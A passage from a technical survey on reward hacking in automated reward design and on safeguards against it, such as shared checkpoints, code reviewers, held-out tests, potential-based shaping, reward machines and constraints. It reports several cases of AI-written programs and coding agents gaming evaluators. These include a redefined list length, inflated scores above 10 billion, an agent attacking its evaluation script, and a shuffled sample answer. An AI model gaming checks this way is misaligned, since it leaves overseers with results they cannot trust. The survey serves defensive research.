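A trial also mixes up the quality of a reward with the luck of the agent that learned from it. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, reduce this problem by starting every candidate from the same point:

1. Pause training and save a checkpoint, which contains the policy and the rest of the learning algorithm's state.
2. Make one copy for each candidate reward and train each copy briefly on its own candidate.
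3. Score all the copies on a common measure, such as success rate.
4. Repeat the comparison and record how often the same candidate wins and by how much.

Their main task is FrankaCabinet, in which a simulated arm has to open a cabinet, with three candidate rewards. One is dense and meant for early training, one follows the task closely, and one is an alternative for later on. Wu and colleagues count a comparison as informative if the same candidate wins at least 75% of the repeats and the lower confidence bound on its lead is above 0.01. In this table, A, B and C stand for the three candidates, the percentages show how often the winner won, and bold marks the informative comparisons:

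| Updates before copying | 50 more updates | 100 more | 200 more | 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
| 1,000 | B, 100% | C, 50% | **C, 100%** | **C, 100%** |
| 1,500 | **B, 75%** | **B, 100%** | C, 50% | **C, 100%** |
| 2,000 | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

Comparisons made after only 500 updates are uninformative because a weak policy rarely reaches the situations in which the rewards would lead it to learn different things. If the arm hasn't learned to reach the handle, how well a reward guides the pull makes little difference. All the copies score close to zero, and small chance differences decide the winner. The percentages also look higher than they should. They appear to come from four repeats, and with three candidates, one must win at least two of the four, so the lowest possible figure is 50%.

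A more competent policy doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. After 1,500 updates, short training runs favour B and the longest runs favour C, and both results pass the test. After 2,000 updates, no result passes. Which reward looks best depends on how long the copies train, which is a problem for an outer loop that has to pick one.

### What the FrankaCabinet results support

Wu and colleagues used their comparisons to choose a schedule that starts with the dense reward and then switches to the one that follows the task. The averages over eight runs were:

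| Training | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward for 50 updates, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward for 100 updates, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The early switch gives the best results, but extra training closes most of the gap in peak success, and the difference in peak between the first and third rows isn't statistically significant (p = 0.305). The gap in final success is more striking because agents trained on the task reward alone lost nearly everything they had learned. The paper is also inconsistent about the peak, since a separate set of results lists only 0.185 for what appears to be the same 50-update switch.

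The timing is a bigger problem, because the best switch comes after 50 updates and the first informative comparison comes after 1,000. These results therefore support a short warm-up on this task more than they support using comparisons to decide when to switch.

Rewards written by language models gave mixed results. In one pool of candidates, the 50-update warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639. In another, it raised peak success only from 0.145 to 0.207, and training without a warm-up had done best in the runs set aside for choosing a schedule. The schedules were indistinguishable on two other tasks, because every schedule reached the maximum score on one and almost no agents learned anything on the other.

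Wu and colleagues also tested automatic selectors that act on the comparisons during training. Three selectors reached peaks of 0.051, 0.092 and 0.113, all worse than using the task reward throughout. Some never switched, some switched too late, and some chose a reward whose advantage didn't last. In a small test, the comparison picked the right candidate every time from three or five, but only half the time from ten, fewer than the 16 that Eureka writes in every round. Comparing ten candidates also took more than three times as long as comparing three.

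Shared checkpoints help catch a reward that a particular agent can't learn from at its current level. They don't make the common measure any sounder, and because the runs are short, repeated selection could favour rewards whose problems appear late in training.

### Reviewing candidates before they become parents

Another option is to inspect each candidate and reject suspicious ones before the next round builds on them. The best-documented examples come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, and Vesper, a similar research system. Both evolve programs that solve a problem directly, rather than rewards for a learning agent, but their outer loop is much like Eureka's. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve gives some of its better-scoring programs to a language model, which alters them to create new candidates. A trick that fools the evaluator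 can therefore spread to many later programs.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) says that such systems require a person to design an "unhackable evaluator" first, which is hard in practice. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Before each run, a critique agent checked the setup for known weaknesses. It caught common problems, but evolution still often produced programs that cheated in new ways. One program defined its own kind of list with a different meaning of "length". AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation code, but this program didn't need to, presumably because the code measured the answer by its length.

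Each candidate needs to be checked, as well as the setup. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends rejecting programs that use forbidden commands, running each program twice on the same input, and suspecting any that finish within microseconds, since they probably contain a stored answer. It also recommends hiding the scoring code from the language model and testing the winning programs on new data. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving a candidate that fails validation a score such as −10,000, so that AlphaEvolve ignores it.

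Vesper adds a second language-model agent that reads each candidate's code after scoring and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags can't become parents. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested this on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles' total area can't exceed the square's, so the radii in a valid packing can't add up to more than √(26 ÷ π), or about 2.88. Without the reviewer, some programs scored more than 10 billion.

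| Model writing the programs | Past results available to it? | Share flagged as cheating | Best valid score with reviewer | Best valid score without reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The more capable model cheated more, at least by the reviewer's count. Ishibashi and colleagues say that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but their figures show a tie in one setting and a loss in the other. Reviewing uses up part of a fixed budget, so the search produces fewer programs. With only two runs per setting, small differences mean little, but there's no sign here that the reviewer led to better solutions. (For the runs without a reviewer, the researchers simply ignored scores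 above 3 when they reported the best result.)

A reviewer would be most useful for problems without such a clear upper limit on scores. A score of 10 billion is obviously false, but a cheat that scored 2.64 would look like a discovery. The study doesn't measure how many such cheats the reviewer missed.

### When cheats get past the reviewer

Even a reviewer that catches most cheating candidates may miss some in a long search. Suppose that 32 of 400 candidates (8%) cheat and that the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all 32 is 0.9³², or about 3%. If it has a 99% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching them all is still only 72%. A single missed candidate with an inflated score could win the round and become a parent of many later candidates. These may inherit the feature that escaped detection, which would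 make the reviewer's later mistakes correlated.

Held-out tests, which are kept hidden while the candidate is being written, are a second safeguard. But *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, found that agents often combine a general solution with a cheat, and so pass many of the held-out tests. It therefore flags any program that passes all the visible tests but fails even one held-out test, and people make the final decision on flagged cases. This rule catches more cheats but also flags some honest mistakes.

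*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The evolved programs improved less on held-out measures than on the ones AlphaEvolve was optimising, and the researchers found unintentional reward hacking. They usually did a small run first and worked out why the held-out results lagged before starting a larger one. This is sensible, but each time a designer changes the setup in response to held-out results, those results become a slightly less independent test.

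The check also needs protection. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolves the software that surrounds a coding agent, partly to make its code safer. In one test, *Harmony Harness* removed the isolation around the evaluator and the automatic restoration of protected files. The agent targeted the evaluation script, and the reported scores were then 100% on every measure. Even with the protections in place, one evolved variant's perfect safety score turned out to be an artifact.

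Some developers put the reviewer's verdict directly into a model's reward. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge examines code that has passed the tests, and any cheat gets a reward of zero. As with the monitor penalties described earlier, that may be too weak a deterrent if an honest failure also gets zero. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) gives cheats −0.5 instead, and its judge reads the code before it runs, so cheating code doesn't have to be run. One such cheat was to shuffle the sample answer supplied with a task and submit it as a solution.

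In Vesper, a reviewer can find the cheating by reading the candidate's code. A bad reward may look harmless, with a term such as 0.02 for a forward step, even though the agent trained on it cheats. A reviewer of rewards would therefore need to examine the agent's behaviour, as the vision-language model in the Reward Design Agent does. An outer loop that optimised against such a reviewer would tend to keep rewards whose agents look good from the available camera angles.

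### Searching for environments where a reward misfires

All the checks so far test an agent in environments somebody has already chosen. A reward for driving may work well on an empty road and fail when two cars leave only a narrow gap. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that looks for such cases during design and shows them to the designer.

The method treats a designer's reward weights as evidence about what the designer wants, but only for the environments the designer has considered. Suppose that a car's reward is

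reward = progress − w × closeness to other cars

On an empty road, closeness is zero whatever the car does, so closeness penalty weights of w = 0.5 and w = 5 produce the same driving. If the designer has tested only that road, we can't infer the intended penalty from their choice of w. If we add a gap between two cars, going through it earns 3 for progress with a closeness of 1, for a return of 3 − w, while waiting earns 1. The car goes through if w is below 2 and waits if it's above 2. Asking the designer what the car should do here is useful because the answer rules out many possible weights.

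To do this for several weights at once, He and Dragan estimate how likely a designer with true weights w* would be to choose the weights w̃:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the tested environments)

The constant β describes how good the designer is at choosing. The method uses this formula to sample plausible true weights. It then picks the candidate environment that should reduce the uncertainty most, typically one where plausible weights lead to different behaviour. The designer watches the car in that environment and revises the weights, and the process repeats.

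He and Dragan tested this method on a simplified task in which a car merges into the leftmost lane, with a reward of six components. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than showing them random environments or the most crowded ones. In one revealing scene, a fairly empty road with two other cars, the current reward led to a crash. Crowded scenes looked harder but were repetitive, and earlier revisions had probably already dealt with their problems.

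They then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. They scored the results on seven criteria, such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the method led to the fewest violations on average in new environments. The experts also rated the behaviour in the proposed environments. In some of the worst-rated scenes, the car violated none of the seven criteria, though in several of these it narrowly avoided a collision.

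This matters if an outer loop replaces the expert, because the obvious way to automate the job is to count violations and revise the reward until there are none. Such a loop would accept the near misses, and it might even favour them if driving close to other cars saved time. The proposed environments help only if whoever judges the results can recognise bad driving that nobody has written a rule against.

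The method also works poorly for requirements that the reward has no component for. It proposes scenes where plausible weights give different results, and no weighting of progress and closeness can show that the car is carrying something fragile. If a designer notices the omission and adds a component, the method re-evaluates all the earlier evidence. But it does not search for scenes that would help the designer notice.

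Finally, the method has to work out the best behaviour for every plausible set of weights in every candidate environment. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 planning problems. A fast planner can solve these together for a simple car, but training a separate agent for each problem would take far too much computation, and He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning. They also assume that the designer can generate realistic environments. If the generator never produces a lagoon with reappearing targets, the search won't find the boat going round in circles.

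## Limits on what an edit may change

Some loopholes will get past every check, so designers can also restrict what an automatic editor may change, or how far training may exploit the edited reward function. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that most edits cannot be safe for every policy, but it leaves one useful exception.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually estimates how close the agent is to finishing. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

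F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses it when it moves back. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted extras are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

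The agent therefore can't increase its total extra reward by walking in a circle. Suppose it leaves s and returns n steps later. The circle earns γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s) in extra reward. The rest of the attempt would have earned −Φ(s), but it now starts n steps later, so it earns −γⁿΦ(s). The total is −Φ(s), the same as without the circle.

Ng and colleagues prove that any added reward without this form can change the best policy in some environment. Klassen (2016), in course slides also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

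### The DoorKey bonus as a potential

The bonus of 0.02 for every forward step in DoorKey can become a potential. Let Φ be 0.02 for every step of progress along the 18-step route to the key, the door and the goal. It is 0 at the start, 0.34 one step before the goal, and 0 once the attempt ends. A step forward from 0.10 to 0.12 earns 0.99 × 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.019, and the step back costs 0.021. With the same assumptions as before, the returns are:

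| Finishes on step | Return with the forward bonus | Return with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 1.30 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1.83 | 0.10 |
| Never | 2.00 | 0 |

The last column is just the discounted goal reward, so the agent now does best by finishing quickly. That would still be true if the language model had written 2 instead of 0.02, although training might go less smoothly.

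When the agent steps onto the goal, the potential drops from 0.34 to 0, so the agent loses 0.34 just as it earns the goal reward. The extras cancel only because of this loss. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that every state in which an attempt can end must have a potential of zero. Suppose the grid also had lava beside the goal, and touching it ended the attempt. If the code left the lava square's potential at 0.34, an agent that stepped into it on step 18 would keep 0.28 for failing close to the goal.

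The potential may also change during training. The same paper cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when it does, and relies on that proof to keep improving the potential with a vision-language model. *Length Value Model* (2026), which is about predicting the length of a language model's answers, cautions that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy.

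If a state's potential is 0.12 when the agent enters it, the next step has to deduct 0.12, even if an update has since lowered the potential to 0.05. Deducting 0.05 instead would give the agent 0.07 in unearned reward. An outer loop that changes the potential only between training runs avoids this problem.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system using a language model's feedback should encode it in a potential function or justify not doing so. It criticises Eureka and Text2Reward for not guaranteeing that the best policy stays the same, and cites Booth and colleagues as evidence that such rewards change it in practice. But people wrote the rewards in that study, so the DoorKey bonus is better evidence.

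### What a potential cannot fix

The guarantee preserves the best policy under the base reward, even if the base reward is wrong. Adding a potential to the CoastRunners score would leave circling the lagoon as rewarding as before. In Osei's cleaning robot experiment, the extra guidance towards dirt was a potential, but the base reward was the score from the cheap sensor, and the robot still learned to cover the dirt.

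Eureka removes the environment's existing reward before the language model writes a new one, so it has no base reward to protect. To get the guarantee, a designer would have to supply a trusted base reward, such as the success test, and let the model write only Φ. A potential also can't penalize actions. The effort component that protected the crockery depends on the commands the arm sends, so it has to be in the base reward.

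Wiewiora (2003) proves that, for several learning algorithms, a potential has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of how good each action is. This head start may be small. In tests on a running humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potentials sped up learning only marginally, though the results were less sensitive to the choice of weights. That would be useful in an outer loop, where nobody checks each weight.

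A bad potential can also waste training time. On their cabinet task, Wu and colleagues tried to smooth the switch between two rewards by using a potential taken from the agent's value estimates. Final success was 0.036, compared with 0.163 for an abrupt switch, perhaps because the estimates were still poor after 50 updates.

In language-model training, the guidance from a potential can disappear. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training commonly uses a discount factor of 1. The potential then adds the same term, −Φ(prompt), to the total reward of every answer to a prompt. If GRPO compares only these totals with the group average, the term cancels out. An algorithm has to give credit to individual tokens or steps to benefit from the potential.

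### Locking parts of the schema

A more direct limit is to fix part of the schema. The template in Language to Rewards did this, and probably performed worse on tasks with robot hands as a result. A designer can also let edits change most of the code but lock a few components or keep their weights within bounds.

Bounds need care because only the ratios between weights matter. In the crockery example, the gentle push beats the hard shove as long as the effort weight is above 0.05, so a lower limit of 0.06 looks safe. But suppose the language model leaves the effort weight at 0.1 and doubles the weight on the box's distance:

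| | Original weights | Distance weight doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | −29 | −49 |
| Hard shove | −33 | −45 |

The shove now earns the higher reward, although the effort component hasn't changed. A new component that rewarded speed could have the same effect. To protect the plates, the designer would have to bound every weight relative to the effort weight and restrict new components. The designer would also have to know to compare these two trajectories.

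### Fixing the order of a task

For tasks with several stages, a designer can use a reward machine. This is a small diagram of stages connected by arrows, and each arrow has an event that triggers it and a reward. A machine for DoorKey could look like this:

| Stage | Event that ends it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent picks up the key | 0.2 |
| Has key | Agent opens the door | 0.25 |
| Door open | Agent reaches the goal | Goal reward |

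The designer fixes the stages and the arrows between them, while the language model may choose the reward values. The agent earns a reward only when it reaches a milestone, so walking in circles or holding the key earns nothing. It can collect each milestone's reward only once because no arrow leads back to an earlier stage.

An arrow back to an earlier stage can reopen the loophole. In DoorKey, the agent can drop the key, and an edit might add an arrow back to the first stage to reflect this. The agent could then pick up and drop the key forever, earning 0.2 every second step for a return of about 10. A program can easily find such a cycle in a diagram this small, but finding one in arbitrary reward code is much harder.

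The fixed order can also be too strict. If the door is already open, an agent that walks straight to the goal earns nothing, because the machine is still in its first stage. Adding an arrow for this shortcut only partly helps because, as Wang and colleagues point out, even one-time bonuses can change which trajectories an agent prefers. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps, and a detour to pick up the key on step 6 takes 18. The direct route earns 0.90 and the detour earns 1.01, so the agent fetches a key it doesn't need.

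Temporal logic expresses similar requirements as formulas, which software can translate into a machine. With F for "at some point", G for "always", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the task in a grid with lava would be:

F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)) ∧ G ¬lava

In words, the agent picks up the key, then opens the door, then reaches the goal, and never touches lava. Both methods work best with events that a program can detect reliably, such as a door opening, rather than terms like "gently", which are harder to define. They also give the agent little help in reaching the first milestone, and a reward that changes gradually, like the bird's novelty reward, doesn't fit into a few stages.

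### Requirements outside the reward

A designer can also take a requirement out of the reward and impose it separately. In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and training solves this problem:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the policy's average return, J_C(π) is its average total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. The outer loop may edit the reward but not the cost or the limit. If the cost is the robot arm's effort and the limit is 60, the limit rules out a policy that always shoves the box (effort 120), whatever weights the language model chooses.

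Training often enforces the limit by putting a price λ on the cost. It maximises J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) and adjusts the price as it goes, with η setting the size of each adjustment:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

An adjustable penalty weight increases while the constrained quantity is above its limit. This is particularly useful with automatic edits. If an edit multiplied the whole reward by ten, a fixed weight would have a tenth of its former effect relative to the reward, but an adjustable weight would increase to compensate.

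However, the limit applies to the average. An arm that pushes the box gently in nine attempts out of ten and shoves it in the tenth has an average effort of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 120 = 48. This is within the limit, but the arm still breaks plates in one attempt out of ten.

Osei tested a simpler version with a fixed price on the cleaning robot. Removing a piece of dirt from the sensor's view raised the robot's score by 1. Covering dirt cost it 2, and so did ending an attempt with dirt it had picked up but not delivered. These are the final results on a single layout:

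| | Sensor score | Dirt delivered (of 4) | Times dirt was covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The penalty removed the incentive to cover dirt, but the deliveries also depended on demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the unpenalised robot's.

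Osei also proves an exact relation for this environment:

gain in sensor score = dirt delivered + cost

Here each covered or undelivered piece of dirt adds 1 to the cost. A hard cap of K on the cost would guarantee that deliveries were at least the sensor gain minus K in every attempt, not just on average. Osei didn't train an agent with such a cap. Osei also reports that the penalised robot abandoned no dirt, but the paper's check of the relation lists a gain of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since the robot covered nothing, that cost must come from a piece it picked up and never delivered.

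The relation is exact because Osei knew both ways of cheating and counted each one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. The objection is fair, but a person can review a few fixed constraints more easily than a reward that changes every round.

### Staying close to a known policy

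Laidlaw and colleagues limit the policy instead of the reward. They start with a base policy that behaves acceptably, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions of the base policy. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

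In the traffic task, average speed goes with short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. People hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation says little about a policy that does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Let μ(s, a) be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The penalty uses a quantity called the chi-squared divergence:

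χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² ÷ μ_base(s, a) − 1

They prove that

true gain ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. Suppose r is 0.8 and the base policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp. If a new policy raises this to 10% and otherwise behaves the same, χ² is 0.82, and the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.54 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true gain. At 50%, it has to rise by about 3 standard deviations. If the base policy never stops on the ramp, the bound guarantees nothing about a policy that does.

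Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the two policies. It is weaker against unusual behaviour because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities. Roughly speaking, doing something 100 times as often counts as 4.6 instead of 100. It also compares only the actions, so it can miss large differences in their results. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

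These are the median true rewards in three of the tasks (higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands):

| Policy | Traffic | COVID | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
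| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking in all three tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it also achieved over 80% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the COVID task it achieved only 11%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that led to the highest true reward, which a designer normally can't measure.

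Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make the same criticism in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and instead choose the strength by worst-case return. They train the policy against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and get better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did worse when the test included features missing from training.

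Liu and colleagues also found that the original method undertrained the neural network that estimates how far the policy has moved from the base policy. As a result, some policies still reached states and actions that the base policy never did. Training the network for longer reduced this problem.

The base policy should stay fixed across repeated edits, because otherwise a large change can be split into small ones that satisfy the bound more easily. Suppose each round's winner becomes the next base policy and each round doubles the time spent stopped on the ramp, so that five rounds raise it from 1% to 32%. If r stays at 0.8, the proxy gain required to satisfy the bound is at most about 0.26 standard deviations in any round, but it would be about 1.9 if the whole increase happened in one round.

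### Stopping training early

Another way to limit exploitation is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. The paper treats each policy as a point given by its discounted action counts. A reward is then a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

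The designer has to supply an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. Eventually it reaches the limits of what is possible in the environment and has to turn. Once its path is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, the true reward could be falling. The gain in proxy return also shrinks as the path turns away, so the rule is to stop when

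gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin θ × ‖R‖

‖R‖ is the size of the proxy reward after removing any part that doesn't affect the ranking of policies. With θ = 30°, training stops when each unit of movement increases the proxy reward by less than half as much as a unit of movement straight in the proxy's direction would.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments, where they knew both rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but using it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle between the two rewards, the outcome can be as bad as without the rule. An edit can also change the true angle, so the designer would need a new estimate after each edit, perhaps from expert ratings of behaviour.

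### Taking the lowest of several rewards

If several reward functions score each step and the agent receives only the lowest score, an exploit raises the agent's reward only if every function rewards it. Suppose three language models each write a reward function for DoorKey, and only one of the three functions includes the forward-step bonus. The other two give 0 for a forward step, so the lowest score is 0 and the agent gets no reward for walking in circles.

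But the minimum also removes useful guidance that isn't in all three functions, such as a bonus for approaching the door. The functions also need matching scales, because one with scores between −100 and 0 will nearly always be lower than one with scores between 0 and 1, so the second has almost no influence. And if the same model wrote all the functions, they may share a mistake. Liu and colleagues tried an ensemble of reward models on a language-model task and found only a limited improvement over the base policy.

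### A small comparison of safeguards

A student project at Stanford tested three safeguards on two simulated robot-arm tasks, picking up and placing an object and sliding an object to a target. GPT-4o wrote the reward functions. The first one for sliding had no bonus for success, so the arm got about as much reward for nearly reaching the target as for reaching it, and it succeeded 14% of the time. Eureka-style refinement raised the success rate to 64% and the correlation mentioned earlier from 0.28 to 0.87.

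The students compared the refined rewards with a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy, the lowest of three rewards, and penalties for rough movement. "Jerky" is the share of steps with an abrupt change in the arm's commands:

| | Pick and place: success | Jerky | Slide: success | Jerky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined reward | 52% | 24.4% | 64% | 14.3% |
| KL penalty | 93% | 57.5% | 58% | 9.9% |
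| Lowest of three | 4% | 0.0% | 52% | 9.5% |
| Rough-movement penalties | 3% | 0.1% | 62% | 4.8% |

Two of the safeguards reduced success on the first task to almost zero. The rewards still correlated with success at 0.97 and 0.99 because they ranked the rare successes above the failures. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn from a reward. The penalties for rough movement also didn't make the arm gentler in every way. In pick and place, overly large commands rose from 15.5% to 59.2% of steps, even though the penalties covered them.

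The KL penalty worked well there only when it was weak. Making it ten times stronger reduced success from 93% to 17%. The students tried only two tasks and picked the strengths in the table after seeing results like these, so the figures don't establish which safeguard is best. But they suggest that designers need to tune each safeguard for the task.

### A written reward as evidence of intent

He and Dragan's search for revealing environments relies on inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Bayes' rule turns their formula for how a designer chooses the weights w̃ into a probability for each possible set of true weights w*:

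P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*) × P(w*)

An agent can plan with all the plausible weights instead of only the written ones. In the earlier car example, suppose the designer wrote a closeness penalty of 0.5 after testing only an empty road, and 0.5 and 5 are equally plausible. Driving through the gap between two cars earns 2.5 with the first penalty and −2 with the second, for an average of 0.25, while waiting earns 1. The car would drive through if it used only the written penalty, but it waits if it averages over both.

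Inferring what a designer wants from reward weights depends on how the weights were chosen. Someone who tunes a reward while watching a robot is at least trying to get the behaviour they want. An outer loop keeps the reward with the highest fitness, so its choice is mainly evidence about the fitness function. If that function ignores broken plates, a low weight on effort is no evidence of whether the owner cares about them. A robot that took this into account would remain uncertain and could choose a gentle push. If it assumed a person had chosen the weight, it might conclude that rough handling was acceptable.

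Selected rewards can also reflect the learner's weaknesses. A method that assumed the learner planned well would misread the bird's novelty reward as a wish for exploration, and AutoRL's small collision penalty as indifference to collisions.

A reward that a language model writes in one attempt may be better evidence, since the model's input at least included the task description and no fitness function selected the result. But the formula treats mistakes as random departures from a good choice, and a model may get the same action code wrong in all 16 candidates. It seems safer to base the inference on what people provide, such as the original instruction and any comments between rounds.

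### What each limit guarantees and costs

A designer can combine several of these limits, for example by using a potential for guidance and a constraint for safety.

| Limit | Guarantee | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Added reward doesn't change the ranking of policies | The base reward is right, and the potential is zero when an attempt ends | Can't put a price on actions, and may speed up learning only slightly |
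| Templates and locked components | The editor can't change the locked parts | The designer included everything that matters | May rule out better rewards |
| Bounded weights | Chosen trajectories stay in the right order, if the bounds cover all the ratios that matter | The designer compared the right trajectories | Less freedom to adapt the reward to the learner |
| Reward machine without cycles | Each milestone pays at most once, in a fixed order | The program detects events correctly | Little guidance between milestones, and no credit for unplanned shortcuts |
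| Constraint on average cost | Average cost stays within the limit, if training succeeds | The cost measures the harm | Lower return, and occasional violations remain possible |
| Penalty for leaving a base policy | A lower bound on true gain | The designer knows the correlation, and the base policy covers the new behaviour | Limits improvement, to 11% of what was possible in one task |
| Early stopping | The true reward doesn't fall during training | The assumed angle is large enough | 10% to 44% of the reward on average in small environments |
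| Lowest of several rewards | An exploit pays only if every reward pays for it | The rewards have different flaws and similar scales | Can remove guidance, with success falling from 52% to 4% in one task |
| Inverse reward design | No general guarantee, but more caution where plausible intentions conflict | The author chose the reward for the behaviour the designer wants | Extra computation and possibly too much caution |
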